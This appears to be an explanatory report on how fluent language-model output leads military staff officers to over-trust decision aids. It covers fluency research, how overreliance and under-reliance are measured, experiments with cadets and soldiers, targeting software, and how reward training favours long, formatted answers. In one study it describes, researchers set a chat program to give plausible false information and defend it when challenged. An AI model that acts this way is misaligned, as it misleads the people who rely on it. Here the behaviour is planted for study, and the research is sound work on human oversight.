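# Interface and output designs that reduce over-trust in fluent military decision aids

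## Why fluent machine text invites over-trust in military staffs

A decision aid is software that gives advice, analysis or drafts to a person who makes the decision. Military staffs have long used such aids for calculation and display. Many of these aids now also write prose because they run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting likely next words from patterns in a very large body of writing. Staff officers ask these models for summaries, courses of action (candidate plans for a commander to choose among) and staff estimates (written assessments from each staff section that support a commander's decision). The drafts are usually easy to read, a quality psychologists call fluency, and readers can mistake that ease for a sign that the text is true.

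Suppose a brigade's logistics officer asks a decision aid whether fuel can reach the forward battalions by the next night. It returns four tidy pages, with the conclusion at the top, a table of consumption rates and a paragraph on routes. One sentence in that paragraph gives a bridge a load limit high enough for full fuel trucks, but the figure is wrong because it comes from a survey that the engineers have since replaced. The sentence has the same tone and layout as the correct ones around it. An officer who checks the fuel table, finds it correct and passes the estimate on will have planned a route over a bridge that can't safely carry full fuel trucks.

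The bridge example is invented, but this kind of error is ordinary. DefenseScoop reported that an AI tool relied on an outdated manual while Army writers were preparing a test on doctrine, a mistake "only caught because the user creating the test was an expert". *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College that compared a conventional staff of 14 students with a team of two, whose AI agents generated the running estimates, which a staff keeps up to date as an operation unfolds. If that arrangement spreads, much smaller staffs will be reading estimates that staffs used to write themselves.

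### Believing and accepting

A logistics officer over-trusts software when the officer believes it is more reliable than it is. This attitude is separate from overreliance, which is the behaviour of accepting wrong advice and can be counted by an observer. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
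|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The user rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but the link is loose. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review of research across several disciplines. An officer with ten minutes left before the briefing may forward a draft despite distrusting it, while another who trusts the draft may still check the bridge out of habit. A questionnaire about trust is therefore not enough to establish whether a design works.

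*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) defines automation bias, the older and broader term, as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, or to hand it too much of one's thinking, even in the face of contradictory evidence. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of the machine gives a false sense of security, because that person is subject to the bias. The essay also illustrates the opposite failure, trusting a system too little. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they do and manual correction makes crashes more likely. A design that only made people more suspicious would do harm in a case like that, so a fair test of any design has to count good advice rejected as well as bad advice accepted.

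### Why polish passes for accuracy

Readers notice when a text is easy to take in, but not always why. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance rate and the easy ones true significantly more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

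Wording has a similar effect. In *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)*, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked participants how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. Participants rated rhyming sayings as more accurate than unrhymed versions with the same meaning. The advantage shrank when the experimenters cautioned them to separate a saying's poetry from its content, which suggests that readers who know about the cue can partly discount it.

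The evidence on assured tone comes from human advisers. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed participants forecasts from two fictitious financial advisers, one of whom gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to believe that adviser was more knowledgeable.

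The participants in these experiments were civilians judging single sentences or stock forecasts, with nothing at stake. The experiments show that the cues work, but not how strongly they would affect a major reading four pages on a familiar subject. Expertise probably helps, as it did with the outdated manual, but a staff estimate often crosses specialties, so a logistics officer may have to judge claims about bridges without an engineer's training.

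There is less direct evidence that tidy structure invites over-trust. Ibrahim and colleagues list structured responses, citations and assertive phrasing among the ways a language model imitates an expert and so signals certainty. Structure may be a stronger cue in a headquarters than elsewhere, because the services teach officers a fixed format for estimates, and a draft in that format looks like the work of someone with that training.

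In a human draft, these cues are poor evidence, but they are worth something. A captain who does not know how much weight the bridge will carry tends to write around the question, or leaves a blank and calls the engineers, and the hesitation often shows on the page. A language model chooses each word by how well it fits the words before it, so it can write that the bridge will carry 60 tons or 30 tons in equally polished prose. Ibrahim and colleagues note more generally that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, which makes the errors hard to detect. Better models make fewer errors, which is a reason to trust the average sentence more, but this does not help the officer find the sentence that is wrong.

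Checking the draft against its sources would not always find the error either. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) separates faithfulness, meaning that a text agrees with its source, from factuality, meaning that it is correct. The bridge sentence is faithful to an old survey, so a check against that survey would not flag it.

Some claims in an estimate cannot be settled by checking a source. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that no system can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what the enemy will do. It also warns that language models can mislead users by presenting wrong information confidently or fabricating justifications. Fluent prose presents a guess about the enemy's intentions in the same kind of sentence as a count of fuel trucks.

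### The tools in use

Most public information about such software in daily military use concerns two American systems. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's web portal to commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the department describes the ChatGPT version as support for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

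More than half of the Defense Department's personnel have used GenAI.mil, though counts of its users conflict. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported its figure at the beginning of July. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher number from another official. Mazol was probably repeating the July count, since the total number of users cannot be smaller than the number in one week. He also said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative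 AI before the present administration took office.

Palantir's Maven Smart System began as an intelligence and targeting tool. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data in one map-based display. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users had doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. From 1 October the Marine Corps has told units at every echelon to give authorised personnel accounts, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

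*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, is the fullest public description of how Maven looks to its operator. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each. The operator selects one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The operator can compare these by time to strike, distance and fuel. People review and validate the labels. CSIS says this process speeds up targeting without loss of judgment, but its figures measure speed and staffing, not how often operators accepted a wrong label.

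Experiments on wording and length are relevant to office drafting but provide little evidence about targeting support. Drafting produces prose, which several people may read and amend before anyone acts on it. Targeting support produces a box or a ranked list, which fewer people review before a weapon is used. There, the misleading cue is the box's clean outline or the top place in the ranking.

The distinction is now between tasks, though, rather than between software systems. Maven has its own language-model tools, including one for analysing documents that users upload, and a former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS said such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. The Marine Corps has added an AI tool for operational reporting (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Frontier models, in turn,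 will go onto the department's secret and top secret networks, according to Mazol.

Units disagree about how much to use language models in planning. According to Breaking Defense (2026), one Army unit found AI useful for parts of its work during an exercise in April 2026 but kept it out of course-of-action development because it judged that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space. An account from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a similar rule, under which the plans officer built the concepts by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. Such rules limit the damage a wrong sentence can do to the plan's central idea, but they still leave the supporting estimates, including the details about the bridge, to the machine.

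### What the screen shows about doubt

Very little is public about how GenAI.mil or Maven displays uncertainty. When GenAI.mil opened, it reminded users to double-check everything it provided, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). A green banner at the top of the page concerned what data users may share, not the reliability of its output. Public descriptions of the later ChatGPT and Grok versions mention files, projects and reasoning modes, but no marking of doubtful claims. CSIS's account of Maven mentions no confidence score beside the yellow boxes or the ranked options, though one may well exist. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a history of Maven's development, omits details of an operational system because they were not "appropriate to publish".

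The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from imagery, puts a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around its AI products, Breaking Defense reported. Like the reminder to double-check everything, this label is the same on correct and wrong products, so it can make a reader warier overall but not warier of the bridge in particular. Other signals encourage trust. In the email that launched GenAI.mil, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, told all personnel to use AI every day and called it a "teammate", while some early users complained to DefenseScoop that they had no clear guidance. Ibrahim and colleagues count organisations that treat AI as authoritative among the causes of overreliance.

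### Where a designer can act

CSET's remedies are mostly for commanders to carry out: setting rules for when a unit may use a decision aid, requiring qualified operators, and keeping records of errors. The software's designers can intervene in three other places.

One option is to remove cues that inflate trust from the text itself, through changes such as shorter answers, plainer formatting and impersonal wording. A shorter, plainer fuel estimate would give the officer less reason to feel assured, but it would not alert the officer to the bridge.

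Hedges, confidence scores, templates that separate facts from judgments, and conflicting answers from a second model are all attempts to show readers which claims to doubt. For example, HemingwAI, an add-on from the contractor ASRC Federal, breaks a model's answer into separate claims, retrieves reference documents for each, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Adams and Banerjee report that it detected false answers 11 to 21% better than a small language model working alone, in runs of 100 questions from a public benchmark. This was the developer's own test, and it measured how well the tool detects false answers, not how well officers use its marks. The marks also depend on the reference library. If the library still includes an outdated survey, the tool can mark a false claim about a bridge as supported.

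The designer can also change the order of the user's work without changing the text. The software might prompt the officer to list the usable routes before it shows the draft, or to name the source of the load limit before the estimate can go forward. This takes time, which a command post may not have, and it helps only if the officer has information about the bridge that the model lacks, or asks the engineers.

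## How overreliance is measured and what experiments with soldiers found

Measuring overreliance requires knowing which advice was wrong. A working headquarters rarely finds that out in time, so researchers run trials in which they know the right answers and plant the errors themselves. In the standard trial, a person answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this format with advice from a language model.

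The first answer lets researchers distinguish reliance from agreement. Suppose the logistics officer already believes that the bridge can carry 30 tons, and the draft gives the same figure. The officer agrees with the draft but hasn't relied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a plain count of agreement groups this officer with one who gave up a different figure for the draft's. The informative trials are those in which the advice contradicts the first answer. If the question has only two possible answers, either the first answer or the advice must be right, and the trial can end in four ways.

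| | The user switches to the advice | The user keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | An error corrected | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | A right answer kept |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates based on this table. The rate of switching to right advice is the number of errors corrected divided by the number of trials in the top row. The rate of keeping one's own right answer is the number of right answers kept divided by the number of trials in the bottom row. Someone who always defers to the software scores 100% on switching and 0% on keeping, and someone who never does scores the reverse, so neither rate is very informative alone. Appropriate reliance requires a high score on both. It therefore depends on telling right advice from wrong, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes in a review of these measures.

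When the answer is a number, an officer can move part of the way towards the advice, so researchers use a different measure, called the weight of advice. It is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. An officer who first guesses 30 tons, reads 60 in the draft and settles on 50 has moved 20 of the 30 tons between the guess and the advice, a weight of about 0.67.

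The standard trial counts how often people switch from their own answer to the aid's, so it fits office drafting poorly. An officer who asks for a fuel estimate usually has no estimate of their own to switch from. Experimenters can still plant errors in some drafts and count how many correct and incorrect drafts the officer accepts.

### Why fewer accepted errors can mean worse decisions

Suppose an officer reviews 100 drafts, of which 80 are right. The officer accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The officer has made 82 correct decisions by accepting 76 right drafts and rejecting 6 wrong ones.

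The software's designer then adds a banner warning that any draft may contain errors, and the officer becomes warier of all of them, accepting 64 right drafts and 10 wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen from 70% to 50%, but the officer now makes 74 correct decisions, fewer than someone who accepted every draft unread. The banner would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance.

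A different design might help the officer tell right drafts from wrong ones, perhaps by flagging load limits that differ from the engineers' latest survey. If the officer then accepts 74 right drafts and 6 wrong ones, 88 decisions are correct.

| | Right drafts accepted (of 80) | Wrong drafts accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 76 | 14 | 70% | 82 |
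| Design that breeds general doubt | 64 | 10 | 50% | 74 |
| Design that helps the user discriminate | 74 | 6 | 30% | 88 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

Combining the two rates into one number can hide the harm a design does. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* includes a ratio of appropriate reliance on right advice to overreliance on wrong advice. For these drafts, the ratio is about 1.4 for the original software (95% divided by 70%) and 1.6 for the banner that makes officers doubt it (80% divided by 50%). The banner therefore scores better, even though the officer makes eight fewer correct decisions with it.

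Counting correct decisions treats both errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. The banner stops users from accepting 4 wrong drafts but leads them to reject 12 right ones, so it is worth using if accepting a wrong draft does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for the bridge, where rejecting a good estimate may mean an hour of rework and accepting the bad one may mean losing a fuel convoy. It is less plausible if the rejected draft contained a correct warning about a minefield. The design that helps users tell right drafts from wrong ones stops 8 wrong drafts and loses only 2 right ones, so it is worth using under almost any assumption about harm.

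Researchers can test any design meant to curb overreliance, from hedged wording to a forced pause, by measuring how much wrong advice it keeps users from following, how much right advice it leads them to reject, and whether they make more correct decisions overall.

### Cadets who judged before they saw the advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the standard trial with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft, for 10 or 7 seconds each, and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials, the cadet then saw advice from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could confirm or change the answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702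 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, from an earlier survey in nine countries that used the same task.

Kahn and colleagues looked for errors in the five easier pictures, where a careful viewer could check the advice against the visible features. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

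The figures for wrong advice understate overreliance, because the denominator seems to include trials in which the advice was right. The percentages are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, about the number of all easier trials with AI advice. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors and the public's 143 by half as many trials, to leave out those with correct advice, gives about 8% and 18%. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. Restricted to trials with wrong advice, it predicted error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are the better estimates, though by either measure the cadets made the error less than half as often as the public.

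The denominator distorts the other result more. Kahn and colleagues coded a cadet as rejecting correct advice whenever the cadet did not switch. They say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. If about half of the 516 trials had correct advice, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of some 258, or 89%. In most of those 229 trials, the cadet had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. The result therefore can't show that cadets reject correct advice eleven times as often as they accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

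Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better than the public on wrong advice because of their military education and exposure to AI, but note that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In untimed practice they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but the regression can't adjust for how hard each group was trying.

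Knowledge of AI is also a doubtful explanation. The comparison group came from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It found that overreliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew much more. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but in the West Point regression a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Horowitz also said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today.

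The advice also came with a label telling some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials after the "high confidence" label and 4.6% after the "low confidence" one. Both figures may be about half the true rates, since the study's descriptive statistics put the cadets' overall switching rate at 14%, but the cadets would still have switched more often after the "high confidence" label. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of well-calibrated trust. It does show that the cadets acted on the label, and outside an experiment a tested system usually deserves more trust than an untested one.

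In this experiment, however, the researchers made the well-tested adviser wrong exactly as often as the untested one, so following the label could not make anyone more accurate. The label also described the adviser's history rather than the aircraft on the screen, whereas a calibrated score would vary from answer to answer. The experiment therefore shows that officers in training respond to a statement about reliability, but not whether such a statement helps them catch errors.

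The trial provides only limited evidence about staff estimates. Every participant committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Judging first may itself protect against overreliance, which is why some designers require it, but officers who open a finished draft don't have that protection. The advice was also a single line identifying the aircraft as friendly or hostile, without argument or polished prose, so the trial did not test whether fluency makes a wrong answer more convincing. There was no chat either, although Defense One described the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". The trial also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, as could happen when an estimate leaves out a damaged bridge.

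### Soldiers who discounted the machine

At first sight, a much larger experiment points towards under-reliance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting aid. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the aid, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), such "explainable AI" features also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

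Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any wrong recommendations, and the outcome described in the essay is whether participants approved a strike. If all the recommendations were equally sound, or if the scenario gave no way to tell whether they were sound, the experiment can measure willingness to approve a strike but not overreliance.

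In the worked example, the officer accepted 90 drafts with the original software, counting both right and wrong ones. That total fell to 74 when the officer doubted all drafts more, and to 80 when the officer got better at telling right drafts from wrong ones. An experimenter who saw only these totals could not tell which design had helped. Likewise, whether an explanation that makes soldiers approve more strikes is an improvement or a danger depends on whether the recommendations are right. The Israeli result is still useful evidence about attitudes, because it counts against the assumption that soldiers defer to a targeting aid merely because it is a machine. It also comes from serving personnel rather than students, although approving a strike in a survey experiment has none of the consequences of approving a real one.

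Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra did plant errors in their study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, which the Australian Army funded. They put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner controlling a remote weapon. In each of 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object approached friendly soldiers, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels of the kind that image-recognition software draws on a screen, some had incorrect labels, and some had none.

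The trainees gave no first answer, so the researchers compared decisions across the three kinds of clip. Overreliance would show up as worse decisions with incorrect labels than with none. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the full report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, gives the share of correct decisions as 78.6% with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the trainees had ignored the labels because they could see the footage so well, so they darkened and blurred it for another round. The labels again had no significant effect, and the trainees did best with incorrect ones, with 72.2% of decisions correct.

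Trainees ignored the labels even though they needed help. In the clearer footage, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% when the same stranger held an unusually shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. This means that most trainees would have shot someone who posed no threat. Correct labels made no measurable difference to decisions. Dobos and colleagues conclude that under-reliance on such software, or even active disregard of it, may be a real and persistent problem.

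Trainees had several reasons to disregard the labels. The briefing warned them that labels could be wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the software after spotting its first mistake, and some found the 20 seconds so long that they felt no urgency. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

With blurred footage, 37.7% of trainees said correct labels had influenced them positively, up from 29.1% with clear footage. People seem to rely on software more when they can see less for themselves. A gunner watching a screen is therefore a poor comparison for a logistics officer reading about a bridge 40 kilometres away, who can't see it.

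### Signs of overreliance during drafting

The experiment closest to office work used civilians. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with a chat program built on GPT-4: rank the usefulness of items in a survival scenario, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the program to give plausible false information, including 11 errors in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and to defend it if challenged. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's finished work.

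A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. Liu and colleagues then grouped similar stretches of activity and looked for groups associated with high or low overreliance. In trip planning, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while people who kept few did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Users with low overreliance also tended to read the task closely before turning to the chat program. In the ranking task, they read the program's answer once and then ranked the items on their own, while users with high overreliance went back to the answer for each item.

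Some people also paused, apparently in doubt, then typed a question to the program and ended up adopting its answer anyway. Their doubt was justified, but the program produced a fluent justification for its wrong answer. An officer who suspects the bridge figure and asks the same model whether it is sure may make the same mistake.

These signs are correlations, and some come from very small groups. Returning to the program for each ranking, for example, was seen in a cluster of seven people. The signs still appeal to designers because software can detect rapid pasting without knowing whether the pasted text is true, and could then interrupt only the users who seem to need it. It would sometimes interrupt the wrong people, since an officer may paste a correct paragraph unread and lose nothing that time, or may check a paragraph by telephone, which leaves no trace in the log. *Signals, Evidence,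 and Context* (2026) makes a related point about records of conversations, which contain what users say next but little evidence of what they believe or later decide.

The scoring has the weakness shown in the worked example. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues counted the errors participants kept but not the good material they threw away, so a participant who ignored the program altogether would have had a perfect score.

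### Which error is the larger military problem

Legal scholars have worried mostly about overreliance. Dorsey and Bo (2025), for example, warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support software could turn operators into passive recipients of its output. Shereshevsky objects that this literature assumes automation bias without evidence and overlooks research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

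The main evidence offered for overreliance in war comes from Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects with little human oversight. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites claims that human checks took less than a minute, and suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue all contributed. The Israeli military maintains in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that trained people make these decisions. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. In an analysis published by Georgia Tech (2026), Jon Lindsay likewise argues that lax rules of engagement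 probably mattered more than automation bias.

If Lindsay is right, the targeting in Gaza provides little evidence about over-trust. An analyst might approve a wrong target because the rules permit it and the unit wants more targets, perhaps without believing the advice. In that case, changing the wording or layout would not have helped much, because the orders caused the errors.

The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes is an example of under-reliance. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied under-reliance less than overreliance, although it can do as much harm, and that some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate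 than they are.

As software improves, general doubt leads people to reject more right drafts for each wrong one they catch. If 95 of the 100 drafts in the worked example were right, and the officer accepted right and wrong drafts at the same rates as before, the warning banner would stop about 14 right drafts for each wrong one. Those rates would probably change, however. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that people using consistently accurate automation made more automation-bias errors than people whose automation varied in accuracy. As models improve, an officer will see fewer wrong sentences and may be less prepared for each one.

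The military experiments may understate overreliance because their aids were wrong so often. Half of the advice at West Point was wrong, and incorrect labels were common enough in Australia that trainees learned to distrust them within a few clips. A staff officer whose decision aid has been right for three weeks has had no such reason to distrust it. The officer also lacks the gunner's view of the scene, and rejecting a draft means having to write one. Overreliance is therefore probably the larger problem in staff drafting, while in targeting the evidence from soldiers weakly suggests that rejecting sound advice is the larger problem. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, because none of these experiments gave serving staff officers long, well-written drafts with only a few errors and counted both the errors they accepted and the sound advice they rejected.

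## Answer length, bottom line first and plain formatting

The easiest change a designer can make to a machine-drafted estimate is to shorten it and remove the headings, bullets and bold type. Extra length and formatting can make a reader more confident without adding any evidence. Length suggests effort, even though a model can write four pages in seconds. Bullets can make one observation look like three separate reasons, a table can make guessed figures look measured, and a heading such as "Assessment" implies that someone has made one.

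In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 79% of participants said they had based their judgments partly on writing style and 61% on formatting, but only 26% on length. However, an experiment that varied length directly suggests that it matters more than readers think.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how accurate people thought a model's answers were with how accurate they were. They recruited 301 Americans online, who each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers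 also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues scored the participants' estimates in two ways. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

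| Model and measure | People reading default explanations | People reading wording matched to the model's confidence | The model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
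| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

People overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Part of the overestimate comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the model had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right, compared with 63% of the full set, and GPT-4o got 63% right, compared with 85%. Someone who expected the model's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The selection can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 did about equally well on both sets (50% and 51%) and its readers had the largest calibration error.

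The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in one of three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. The model had already chosen its answer, so a longer explanation could not make it more accurate.

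People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation. Cutting length can therefore correct over-trust, but it lowers confidence in right and wrong drafts alike, as the warning banner does in the worked example.

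Some of the extra length in the long explanations was added reasoning, which an engineer might have used to spot a mistake. These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do that, as does the logistics officer with load limits.

Steyvers and colleagues then used data from the second experiment, without running a new trial, to estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match that confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low and "I am sure" when it was high. Calibration and discrimination both improved, as the table shows. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best scores on the same data, which inflates the result, but for GPT-3.5 the average scores across all the cut-offs they tried were still better than those for the default explanations.

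However, matched wording did not improve people's decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which answers to doubt was little use to people who didn't know a better one. The same wording might help more in a headquarters, where an officer who doubts a load limit can telephone the engineers.

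All three models are now several generations old. Newer models are right more often, but the finding about length concerns readers, so it would probably hold for newer models too. Whether it extends to a four-page estimate is less certain, because the extra length may make a tired major skim rather than feel reassured.

### How training may reward length and formatting

Developers usually refine a language model by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This process can amplify a slight human preference for longer or tidier answers, because the language model learns to produce more of whatever scores well.

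In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the answers annotators preferred on general questions were 9% longer than the rejected ones and had about 50% more bold phrases. The researchers trained a reward model on the general, science and coding comparisons, and used it to refine a version of Meta's Llama 3.3. On one benchmark, that model's average answer grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900, and the average number of headings rose from 0.7 to 6.6. The reward model had picked the better of two concise answers 85% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the worse answer was wordier.

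A second reward model, trained on multilingual comparisons in which the preferred answers were only 4% longer, left the length of Llama's answers almost unchanged. Answer length therefore depends on the data a developer chooses, and a defence department buying a model could ask for shorter answers. The longer answers scored higher on quality benchmarks, but the graders were AI models and may have the same bias towards length.

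In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. The reward models they tested as judges preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. People largely shared the preference for lists. The reward models and people disagreed most about padding and vagueness, so human taste alone doesn't explain AI verbosity.

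### Preferring an answer and accepting a wrong one

Users' preference for a format is weak evidence of over-trust. They may like bold type because it makes an answer easier to search, and still catch the answer's mistakes just as often. The largest recent study of formatting, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), measures preference. It analysed about 137,000 votes on a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Answers with more bold type won more often, even after adjusting for length, vocabulary and other formatting, while lists made almost no difference. These are correlations, and some formatting may just accompany good answers, since rankings adjusted for style matched independent tests of ability no better than the raw rankings did.

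Experiments that count how often people accept errors are more useful here. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers and a response from an invented model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the response, whether it was right or wrong. As in the work by Steyvers and colleagues, the explanation added reasons as well as words, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

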